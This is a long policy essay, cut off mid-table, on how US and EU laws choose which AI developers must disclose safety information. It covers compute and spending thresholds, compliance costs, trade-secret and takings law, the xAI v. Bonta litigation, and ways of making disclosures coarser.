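Lawmakers can also combine thresholds. Arnold and Bernardo suggest using compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests for models above it. This would exempt large but harmless models, but it would miss dangerous models below the filter because nobody would test them. To catch those, a law needs a lower filter or another way to cover them, such as the capability criterion in H.R. 8094.

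Arnold and Bernardo called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and warned that California's legislators would probably leave it out. To calm fears of agency overreach, they proposed writing a purpose into the law, such as limiting updates to the most advanced models in some field or those that substantially increase a named risk. The legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition and left only the yearly recommendations, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Even Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which supports the law's limited reach, argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps the definition of "frontier" up to date.

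Bommasani and colleagues say the choice of threshold should start from the rule's purpose. On that principle, a high threshold suits a duty to warn, but a rule meant to keep dangerous tools from people who would misuse them would need a much lower one.

### What the duties cost small developers

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) advocates for startups, which it calls "Little Tech". In *AI Model Facts*, an undated post on the firm's website, Perault argues that disclosure is much more expensive than it looks. Because the law penalizes inaccurate or incomplete statements, a company has to pay people to gather the information and check it for errors. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers, while a startup may not have a general counsel. If every state requires something different, the startup has to comply with all of them using the people who should be building its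 product. Perault expects this to concentrate the market in the biggest companies in the long run, and would accept a mandate only if its public benefits clearly outweighed the cost to startups.

Perault also thinks that many of the proposed mandates violate the First Amendment. American courts allow governments to compel commercial disclosures mainly when the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is not undue. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* and *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against California laws that made companies assess risks to children or report on how they moderate content. Perault expects courts to rule the same way on laws that make AI developers speculate about future dangers. If Perault is right, the First Amendment protects Google as much as any startup, so this is an objection to the duties themselves rather than a reason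 to set a high threshold.

Perault's alternative is a short fact sheet. It could give the training data's cutoff date, the release date, the supported languages, the location of the company's headquarters, links to its terms of service and perhaps scores on standard benchmarks. Every developer of a base model would publish one, whatever its size. Startups that fine-tune someone else's model would not have to, because they cannot vouch for the original training.

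The sheet closely resembles the short report that California already requires from frontier developers below the revenue threshold. Neither document has to cover catastrophic risk. Perault's plan would reach many more companies than the state laws do, but it would give the public much less information about danger than the reports that large frontier developers must provide.

Neither Perault nor Belfield estimates the cost of compliance, though Belfield says it would be a small fraction of the cost of development. They can both be right, since they have different companies in mind. Suppose that a framework, its upkeep and a yearly audit cost $2 million. That is 0.4% of the $500 million that the specialist in the previous section spends on AI each year, but 20% of the budget of a startup with $10 million a year. The $2 million is invented, but the real figure would have to be enormous to burden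 the leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026.

The startup with $10 million could not afford a training run that reaches the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Such a run would cost about $112 million at $2 per chip-hour, using the Commission's assumptions about the H100. Perault's argument, though strong against rules that cover everyone, is therefore fairly weak against a threshold this high.

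Estimates of how many companies the high threshold covers are rough. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States in 2025, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* says SB 53 applies to "only a handful of actors".

### Whether narrow duties favor the leaders

Duties that fall only on the biggest companies should help everyone else. The opposite worry is that they could entrench the companies they cover.

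Some observers fear that companies will keep a model just under 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to stay under the revenue threshold, to avoid the duties above it. Brookings calls this a "regulatory cliff". Challengers that did this would remain smaller than they needed to be. This seems unlikely for a company with a real chance of catching the leaders, because it would be giving up a better model to avoid some paperwork. It is more plausible for a company that would only just cross a threshold.

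A threshold can also be too low, or become too low as the frontier moves. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill to lawmakers, and *Politico* published it. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks said that the draft, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks added in November that such a threshold could give better-funded laboratories an edge. The complaint has some force, because at $2 per chip-hour a run of 10^25 operations costs about $11 million, which many startups could raise. It is much weaker against the state laws, because a startup that crosses their higher compute threshold but earns little owes only the short report, plus reports of any critical safety incidents.

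Critics on the safety side had nearly the opposite complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and seemed to put Anthropic's business interests first. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

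Sacks thinks the draft covers too many companies, and Hashim thinks it demands too little of them. Both could be right. A law with both faults would suit a large incumbent, because the duties would be light for it but would burden smaller rivals more.

Leading companies have backed the existing laws too. Anthropic supported SB 53, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the shared framework of the state laws as the basis for a national standard. These endorsements are a reason to look closely at what the companies left out of the rules they support, though they don't show that the laws are bad. Both companies were already publishing system cards, so a duty to publish them requires little extra work.

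### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would still limit the duties to a few large developers, but would stop using training compute to identify them. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball co-wrote the proposal before joining the White House's science and technology office.

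Ball and Ramakrishnan take bank regulation as their model. Regulators have to watch the bank itself because its products can become dangerous overnight if its processes fail. Drug regulators can concentrate on the product, since a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because the safety of a widely used AI system depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

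They also think compute will get harder to count. If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, should the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the computing it does for customers count as training? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold, does the law cover the new model? Legislators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and the answers would soon be out of date.

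A company-wide rule also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Under the state laws, a new or substantially modified model triggers a transparency report, so somebody has to decide which modifications are substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they have found. Between reports, the companies would also disclose any big decision likely to add a lot of ability or risk, whether or not they called the result a new model.

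The state laws already use a model's compute to identify the developer, then impose duties about internal use, security and governance that apply to the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this kind of mixture of model-based and company-based regulation as a sensible intermediate step.

One objection is that a company could evade a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. One answer is that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, evasion would be easy to spot. This is fairly convincing if legislators draft the rule carefully, but the FRONTIER Act's odd definition of an affiliate suggests they may not.

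Arnold and Bernardo object that the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves, while the companies that make them vary considerably. A threshold should track risk and be clear, measurable and verifiable, and they think compute currently meets these criteria best. Developers usually know their compute to within a factor of ten, which is enough for most of them to tell whether the law applies.

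Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the worry that dangerous abilities will spread to companies well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer for those companies. They argue that the most advanced developers would still pose distinctive risks and need rules of their own. This is true, but it means company-based regulation is only part of a solution.

They also claim that a spending threshold would need less frequent revision than a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models. Epoch AI's figures make this doubtful. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, less than half of their $1 billion threshold, although salaries and other research costs would bring it closer. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $1 billion on compute and infrastructure about every nine days. The same threshold that might have missed a leading developer in 2023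 could soon cover companies far from the frontier.

### Hard cases

The research lab from the previous section, which has spent $5 billion and earned nothing, is the easiest of the hard cases to resolve because it can afford a compliance staff and only the revenue test exempts it from the heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover the lab because it spent $2 billion last year, and could have covered it before it finished training any model.

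California's law might still cover the lab because of its investors. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that the affiliates whose revenue counts could include major investors. The lab's duties might then depend on how much control its backers have, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A law that covered developers with either high revenue or high spending, as Anthropic suggested, would avoid this.

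Size is a much worse guide to the risk from a foreign developer of open weights. If the distiller from the previous section were a foreign company and posted its model online, the American compute thresholds would still not cover it. Even if they did, a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American office, and a penalty would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

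Belfield suggests that governments could allow access to advanced chips only to developers who follow the rules. This would put pressure on foreign developers who need many chips, but much less on one that distills existing models. Arnold and Bernardo would generally exempt open models, and restrict them only if somebody shows that they materially increase a specific risk and that milder measures would not be enough. Showing this would require testing, which a government or university can do on open models without the developer's permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that strict controls on possessing models would work without close international coordination, and would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Disclosure by leading American developers still helps, because defenders learn from it which abilities to expect soon in open models.

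A company that modifies another developer's model may need very little compute to make it more dangerous. It might download an open frontier model and train it on laboratory records, as the testers in the virus example did. The modified model still seems to be a frontier model under the wording in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, because the compute count includes the original training run. But the company is not a frontier developer, so there can be a modified frontier model that no frontier developer is responsible for.

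*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends excluding the compute used to create existing open resources from a developer's total. This is fair to small companies because it counts only their own effort, but it makes the total almost useless for judging what the finished model can do.

Perault is right that the company cannot describe training it did not carry out, but it does know what it changed. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that the law can apply a requirement to only one of several similar models when covering the others would just duplicate paperwork, but that rules against specific dangers may have to cover derived models too. On that basis, a legislature could require anyone who trains a frontier model further on dangerous pathogens, or removes its safeguards, to test the new version and report the results before releasing it. This duty would depend on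 what the company did to the model and would not apply to the great majority of startups, but it would not stop someone who modified a model in secret.

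## What counts as a trade secret in frontier AI

The American state transparency laws let the developers they cover withhold trade secrets. The legal definition of a trade secret includes much more than recipes and source code.

### The legal test

Under American federal law and the laws of most states, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

- It is secret in fact. Competitors do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out.
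- It is valuable because it is secret. A competitor who learned it could profit from it.
- Its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it, such as limiting access and making staff sign confidentiality agreements.

The legal scholar Julius Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, points out that almost any information can qualify as a trade secret. Companies have claimed trade secrecy over fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, the diversity of their workforces, and the algorithms that courts use to help decide prison sentences.

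No office examines trade secrets in advance, as a patent office examines inventions. Courts often test a claim only when someone contests it, so a company that is unsure whether its information qualifies has good reason to claim that it does. Oregon's experience with drug prices suggests how numerous such claims can become. A 2018 law there requires drug manufacturers to report on large price increases and lets them mark parts of their reports as trade secrets. By May 2020 they had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report, according to Judge Lucy Koh in the Ninth Circuit's 2025 ruling in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. The manufacturers' association put the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023. Oregon can publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it, but it had never done so. These figures don't show how many claims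 would survive in court.

The table applies the test to seven kinds of information that a frontier developer might hold. The ratings are judgments, and a court could disagree with any of them.

| Information | Strength of the claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very strong, unless the developer has released them | Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it |
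| Training methods | Strong for a new technique, weak for standard practice | Rivals could copy a new technique, but already know the standard ones |
| Data mixture | Strong for exact proportions and filters, weak for broad categories | Most developers draw on the same broad categories |
| Amount of compute | Moderate for the exact figure, weak for a range | The exact figure helps rivals estimate other things |
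| Safety-test procedures | Strong if the procedure also gets more ability out of a model, otherwise fairly weak | Rivals could use the procedure to improve their products |
| Failed experiments | Fairly strong | Rivals could avoid the same mistakes |
| The bare fact of an ability | Plausible before release, weak afterwards | Customers can see most abilities for themselves |

Model weights have the strongest trade secret claim in the table, but none of the transparency laws discussed here requires a developer to publish them. The laws require information about tests, safeguards and data, and the strength of a claim to that information depends on how detailed it is. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that companies can more easily claim "nuts and bolts" information, because a competitor can copy it directly. General descriptions reveal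 less. For example, a developer that has invented a better way to filter its data can say that it filters its data without saying how.

The exact amount of compute used to train a model can help rivals work out the model's size or how much data it was trained on. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6 × P × D), so anyone who knows two of these numbers can calculate the third. A rival who knew that a model had 400 billion parameters and took 9.6 × 10^25 operations to train could work out that the developer had used about 40 trillion tokens of text. A range reveals much less. Any company that publishes a framework because SB 53 requires it has already told its rivals that it trained, or set out to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.

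A single document about a safety test can contain both trade secrets and unprotected information. In the virus example, the laboratory records are probably a trade secret if the company compiled them itself and guards them, but standard testing practice is not. Hattingh's 2025 article describes a harder case, in which a developer invents a very efficient test that a competitor could rebuild from its basic idea alone. The developer might lawfully withhold the entire procedure, and the public would have no way to judge the result.

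Knowledge of what does not work can save a competitor months of computing time. But legal definitions of a trade secret differ, and the Oregon drug law's definition protects information "used in a business", which does not clearly cover an abandoned experiment. Failed safeguards are a more troubling example. If a developer found a safeguard easy to defeat, rivals that rely on the same safeguard would benefit from knowing. That benefit might make the finding a trade secret, but it is also the reason for wanting the finding published.

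Hattingh suggests that even the fact that a developer has achieved, or is pursuing, a particular ability could be a trade secret. This is plausible before release, because rivals who learn that something is possible know better where to spend their money. After release, safeguards might keep a dangerous ability hidden, but by then the company's main reason for hiding it may be to avoid bad publicity. That reason does not make it a trade secret, because the value of the secret has to come from what others could gain by knowing it.

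### Keeping quiet for security

The state laws let developers redact documents to protect security as well as trade secrets, and developers can easily confuse the two. Suppose testers find a phrase that makes a model ignore its safeguards. The phrase would be a poor trade secret because competitors would have little use for it, but publishing it would help anyone who wants to misuse the model. A cheaper way to schedule a training run would be valuable to competitors but of little use to a criminal. The laboratory records in the virus example could be sensitive for both reasons.

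Whether information is kept secret for commercial or safety reasons affects who can safely read it and how long it should stay secret. A government official with no stake in the business can usually read a trade secret without harming its owner, but a recipe for a virus should reach as few people as possible, inside or outside government. A training method loses its commercial value once rivals have caught up, while a flaw in a safeguard remains dangerous until somebody fixes it. A government can also compensate a company for a lost trade secret, but no payment would undo the release of a pathogen.

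### When publication counts as taking property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets if state law treats them as property. Publication destroys that property, because publicly known information cannot be a trade secret. A company can therefore argue that a law forcing it to publish its trade secrets takes its property, and that the government owes it compensation.

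Monsanto made pesticides. It had to register them with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell them, and its applications included formulas and test data. Koh explains that the Court treated the data differently depending on when Monsanto had submitted it:

- **Before 1972**, the pesticide statute did not address publication. Monsanto had no promise of secrecy and worked in an industry that had long been a focus of public concern and regulation, so it could not reasonably expect the EPA to keep the data secret forever.
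- **From 1972 to 1978**, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the statute barred the EPA from publishing what they marked. Publishing that data later could be a taking, because it broke an explicit promise.
- **After 1978**, the statute let the EPA publish all health, safety and environmental data, even if a company called it a trade secret. Monsanto knew this when it submitted the data, and it got the right to sell its pesticides in return. The Court held that this was not a taking, as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

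The Court did not stop the EPA from publishing even the data from the middle period, but left Monsanto to seek compensation. Hattingh's 2025 article overstates this result when it describes the Court as striking down part of the law.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) concerned a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if doing so could reduce risks to public health. Nobody had promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but Hattingh reports that the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, found that they could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. This precedent should worry legislators more than *Monsanto* does, because it suggests that companies can acquire a right to secrecy if governments have never required disclosure.

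The ruling does not bind courts in California, however. The First Circuit itself was less protective of trade secrets in a later case about pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug plans for insurers and employers. Koh notes that the controlling opinion in that case said the managers should have expected possible disclosure in such a heavily regulated industry.

Courts judge most takings claims of this kind by three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), a dispute over an office tower that the owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build above it. The factors are:

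1. whether the law upsets a reasonable expectation on which the owner based its investment;
2. how much economic harm the law does to the owner;
3. the character of the government's action, including the public purpose it serves.

There is no formula for weighing the Penn Central factors, so companies would prefer to prove a "per se" taking, which requires no weighing. A government commits one when it physically acquires property or removes all economically beneficial use of land. In *Stolfi*, the drug manufacturers argued that publishing a trade secret had the same effect. Koh disagreed, because the Supreme Court had used the Penn Central factors in *Monsanto*, the rule about total loss came from a case about land, and some publications might leave a trade secret with part of its value.

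Koh then found that none of the three factors helped the manufacturers. On expectations, the drug industry has a long history of regulation, and Oregon's trade secret statute had allowed disclosure in the public interest since 1987. Manufacturers who sold drugs in Oregon also knew the terms, as Monsanto did after 1978. They replied that permission to sell a legal product is not a favor from the government, and cited a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell 53% of a raisin crop as a fair exchange for the other 47%. Koh acknowledged that the argument had some support but thought drugs were closer to pesticides than to raisins.

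*Stolfi* is a narrow victory for disclosure. The manufacturers challenged the law as a whole, before Oregon had published anything, so they had to show that every publication would be a taking. A company could still win a challenge over a particular secret. The manufacturers' takings claim also targeted only publication, not the requirement to give the information to the state, which suggests that confidential reporting is much less vulnerable to such a claim.

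### How exemptions written now shape later claims

Today's exemptions may affect future lawsuits because so much depends on what a company could reasonably expect. This is Hattingh's main worry in the 2025 article. If a state lets developers redact any trade secret, however important to safety, they can later say they built their business on that protection. Hattingh would write a public-interest exception into the laws now, before such expectations become established.

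*Stolfi* supports this argument. Oregon's exception had been law for decades, and it counted against the manufacturers in court. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on the free speech issue, agreed that the exception made any expectation of absolute secrecy less reasonable.

But *Monsanto* makes the worry less serious. Congress withdrew its promise of secrecy in 1978, and Monsanto had no claim over anything it submitted afterwards. A state could narrow its exemption in the same way if it gave notice and applied the change only to later disclosures. Companies' strongest claims would cover what they had filed under the old rule, and in AI much of that would soon lose its commercial value.

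The difficult case is a method that a developer invented under the old rule and still uses under the new one. The test in *Monsanto* depended on the law in force when the company submitted its data, which would favor the state. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) instead describes the test as depending on the law in force when the company developed the information. On that reading, a developer could keep its old expectation under the new rule, which would justify Hattingh's urgency.

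### xAI v. Bonta

These arguments are now before the courts in a case about AI. On December 29, 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and is now part of SpaceX, sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta to block AB 2013, the state's training-data law. The law took effect three days later.

AB 2013 makes developers post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the twelve topics it must cover, which fall roughly into four groups:

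- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- **Contents:** the types of data, the number of data points, and whether the data include material under copyright or other intellectual property rights, personal information, or aggregate consumer information.
- **Use:** how the data serve the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them, and whether it used synthetic data.
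- **Dates:** when the developer collected the data, whether it is still collecting them, and when it first used them.

Developers may give dataset sizes as ranges, and may estimate them for datasets that keep changing. The law covers systems, including free ones, released to Californians since January 1, 2022, and substantial updates to them. It exempts some security, aviation and defense systems. Unlike SB 53, it has no threshold for company size and no exception for trade secrets. It sets no penalties of its own, and the attorney general would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

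#### The takings claim

xAI argues both that AB 2013 is a per se taking and that it is a taking under the Penn Central factors. Its complaint, which IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* quotes, says its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public." In its appeal, xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. This is its best argument on the facts. A competitor may not need to know how xAI filters an archive if it learns that the archive was worth buying.

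California replies that the law requires only general descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries without suing. xAI has also posted one, which names broad groups of sources. Sokhansanj thinks that if the attorney general accepts summaries like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI would probably have to show that complying would reveal its secrets even though it does not reveal theirs. In the 2026 article, Hattingh knows of nobody who has ever won a per se claim over trade secrets, and adds that disclosing only clues to a secret would not be enough to support one.

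xAI has a stronger case on expectations, at least for its older models. California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, but the law reaches back to 2022. xAI says it learned of the rules only a full year after it started work. A company can avoid a new condition by staying out of the market, but it cannot go back and decide not to have released a model. AI developers also lack the drug industry's long history of regulation, which was one of Koh's main reasons for ruling against the manufacturers.

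On the other hand, nobody promised xAI secrecy. Its position before September 2024 is closer to Monsanto's before 1972, when the law was silent, than to Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978. Hattingh adds that there is no tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data, and that California already requires disclosures about the chemicals in cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. For models developed after September 2024, xAI's argument that it expected secrecy is weak. The claim about older models is more uncertain, but it is probably worth less money because those models are far behind the frontier.

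The two sides disagree most about the third factor, the public purpose. xAI doubts that the public would understand or care about the summaries. Hattingh answers that training data can reveal a model's likely biases and gaps, its exposure to "data poisoning" (harmful material planted in the data), and whether it was trained on questions from the tests that developers use to advertise it. Hattingh concedes that a regulator could meet some of these needs by reading the information in confidence.

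#### The vagueness claim

xAI says AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague because it does not explain how to comply. It is true that the law does not define a "high-level summary", and when Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026 the attorney general had issued no guidance. But this argument sits uneasily with the takings claim. If nobody can tell how much detail the law requires, it is hard for xAI to show that the law requires it to reveal a secret.

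California has a similar problem. Insisting that vague summaries are acceptable helps it against the takings claim, but vague summaries are less useful to consumers. California needs the summaries to be useful to defend the law against xAI's third claim, about free speech.

#### The compelled-speech claim

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In its January 2026 motion, xAI called AB 2013 "a content- and viewpoint-based requirement", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Much depends on which test the courts apply:

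- **Strict scrutiny**, which xAI wants, requires a compelling government interest and a law closely fitted to it.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** requires a law that directly advances a substantial interest and is not much broader than it needs to be.
- **The Zauderer test**, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, lets a state require factual and uncontroversial disclosures about a product if they are not unduly burdensome.

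On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction that would have stopped California from enforcing AB 2013 against the company while the case continued. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling relied partly on *Stolfi* and distinguished *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the earlier content moderation case. The law in that case made social media companies reveal opinions on politically contested subjects, while AB 2013 mostly requires facts about a product.

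xAI appealed. It argues that commercial speech means speech that proposes a sale, and that *Stolfi* concerned reports to a state agency, not statements that a company must publish itself. LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026), which a nonprofit filed in support of California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, calls the second distinction irrelevant to the points that Bernal took from *Stolfi*. That may be right about those points, but the distinction matters elsewhere. One of Koh's reasons for finding the Oregon law narrow enough was that the state published the information, which left the companies free to speak for themselves. California could probably remove this objection by collecting the summaries and posting them on its own website.

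LASST's best argument is that AB 2013 works like an ingredient label. Governments make food companies disclose saturated fat because the companies don't want to advertise it. LASST also points out that xAI itself compared training data to ingredients while arguing about trade secrets at a February hearing. The comparison is strong on free speech but helps California less on takings, because the company won *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a case about ingredients.

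Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because the law lists twelve open-ended topics and does not define "high-level". The court had not published a decision by November 28. It is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so its decision may not settle the constitutional claims. Bernal has paused the rest of the case in the meantime, but developers still have to comply with the law.

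#### What the case means for other laws

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry mainly about xAI's speech claim. If the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law could be at risk. A win for xAI on takings or vagueness would probably do less damage, because those laws let developers withhold trade secrets. Sokhansanj calls such a provision a "safety valve". So the exemptions that Hattingh criticizes also make the laws harder to challenge as takings, but don't protect them against the speech claim.

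SB 53 may be even more vulnerable than AB 2013 to a free-speech challenge. AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose what data they used. In a frontier AI framework, a developer has to explain which risks it considers catastrophic and why its precautions are adequate, which requires judgment. In *Stolfi*, Judge Bea accepted that Oregon could demand a drug's prices, its time on the market and its total sales revenue, but would have struck down the requirement that manufacturers explain why they raised prices. A court that followed Bea might let California require a list of datasets but not parts of a risk assessment. California could answer that preventing mass deaths is a much stronger reason for disclosure than helping people choose a chatbot.

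California's supporters expect it to win the case. Ben Rashkovich of LASST told Transformer that the courts would probably side with the state, and another supporter compared a loss to an existential risk, unlikely but very harmful if it happened.

The Supreme Court could change the rules first, because the drug manufacturers have asked it to review *Stolfi*. According to SCOTUSblog's summary in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*, they ask which free-speech test applies to reporting requirements and whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret. xAI (2026) also filed a brief in that case, arguing that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limiting principle. *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026) reports that the Court asked the federal government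 for its opinion on June 22, 2026.

### Who weighs the interests in Europe

The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive defines a trade secret in nearly the same way, requiring secrecy, commercial value that comes from the secrecy, and reasonable steps to keep the information secret. But the directive leaves in place any EU or national rule that requires companies, in the public interest, to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities. A company cannot use the directive to avoid such a rule just by proving that its information is a trade secret.

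*CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025, shows how trade secrets can be weighed against a right to information. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law gave CK a right to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision, but Dun & Bradstreet said its method was a trade secret.

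The Court held that the company had to give CK an understandable explanation of how it had used the personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the interests and decide how much CK could see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that denied people access, as a general rule, when access would endanger a trade secret.

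This procedure would help with a problem in the xAI case. California says that xAI has not identified a secret, but xAI has an obvious reason not to describe one in public. A judge who has read the full information in private could decide whether a summary would reveal a secret. American judges can also examine documents in private, but usually only after someone sues. Under the state frontier laws, the developer initially decides what to withhold.

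*CK*, however, concerned one person's right to an explanation, not public disclosure. A regulator might reasonably let a single customer see information that it would keep from competitors. The process was also slow. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had explained too little, and more than five years later the parties were still arguing over how to enforce that ruling.

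## Disclosing in coarse detail

In *CK*, someone had to read the secret before deciding how much of it to release. Coarse disclosure is simpler, because the developer publishes a less detailed version and keeps the rest secret. Whether that works depends on how much detail the public needs and how much a rival could use.

### Ways to make a disclosure coarser

A developer or regulator can do this in at least six ways:

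- A summary describes something in words and leaves out the particulars. For example, a developer might write that it filters its training data for quality without explaining how.
- A category groups many details under one heading. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly publish how they divide their computing power. In their example, a company uses 64% for research into more capable models, 19% to serve customers and 4% to run safeguards. An independent auditor would check the figures.
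- A range gives an upper and a lower limit.
- A yes-or-no answer tells readers only which side of a threshold something falls on. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, reports that Anthropic said its Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model.
- A total across companies adds their figures together, such as the number of safety incidents at all frontier developers in a year.
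- Delay keeps the exact detail secret until it matters less.

Publishing only totals gives companies little protection when few of them report. If two developers report their incidents and an official publishes the sum, each can subtract its own number to find the other's. A total for the five to ten American frontier developers that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted would hide more, although a few companies could still pool their figures to work out the rest.

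Delaying publication suits a training method that rivals will soon match. It is useless for a warning, which people need immediately, and a fixed delay is risky for a flaw in a safeguard, because the flaw may still exist when the delay ends.

### Two examples at four levels of detail

The first table shows what readers would learn about a developer's training data mixture, meaning the kinds of data it uses and the share of each. The rounded shares come from a sample answer in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, and the rest is invented. The report lists Google's answers to a transparency questionnaire beside the standard for each question.

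| Level of detail | What the developer publishes | What the public learns | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Social media, code, news and scientific papers" | Very little, because most developers use these | Almost nothing |
| Ranges | Code 20–40%, scientific papers 1–10%, and so on | Roughly which subjects the developer emphasized | Whether its own mixture is very different |
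| Rounded shares | Social media 40%, code 30%, news 20%, shopping pages 5%, scientific papers 5% | How heavily the model relies on each kind of source | A starting point for its own experiments |
| Full detail | Every dataset, its exact share at each stage of training, and the filters | Whether the data include a particular book, dangerous material or the questions from a public test | Most of the recipe |

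The second table uses the virus example again. Suppose the test has 100 laboratory problems, and the company has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 60.

| Level of detail | What the developer publishes | What the public learns | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Above our threshold" | That the company now owes the safeguards it promised | That a model can reach this level |
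| Range | Between 60 and 80 problems solved | Roughly how far above the threshold the model is | Roughly how its own model compares |
| Score and outline of the method | 72 solved, after extra training and up to 50 attempts at each problem | How hard the testers tried | Little, if other leading developers test in the same way |
| Full detail | The problems, laboratory records, software and the model's answers | Researchers can repeat the test, but criminals can also read it | How to get the same extra ability from its own model |

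The public and the rival both gain most from full detail about the data mixture, so the public's interest conflicts with the developer's interest in secrecy. With the test score, the public gets much of what it needs from the first line and the outline of the method, while the rival gains most from the last line. If a law required the same level of detail about every subject, developers would therefore disclose too much about some or too little about others.

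The outline of the method matters most when the result is reassuring. A developer could report that a model is "below our threshold" after three months of determined testing or after a single afternoon of cursory testing. Without publishing its laboratory records, the developer could help readers tell the difference by disclosing roughly how long the testers worked, roughly how many attempts they gave the model, and whether they trained it further.

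### Measuring what a number gives away

Information theory can be used to compare levels of detail by measuring information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers seemed equally likely beforehand.

As an illustration, suppose a rival thinks that a model's training compute lies anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, evenly on a log scale. The rival considers a figure between 10^25 and 10^26 exactly as likely as one between 10^26 and 10^27. Its uncertainty covers two factors of ten. If a disclosure narrows this to w factors of ten, the rival gains:

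bits = log2(2 ÷ w)

| What the developer publishes | Factors of ten still possible (w) | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| "Above 10^26" | 1 | 1 bit |
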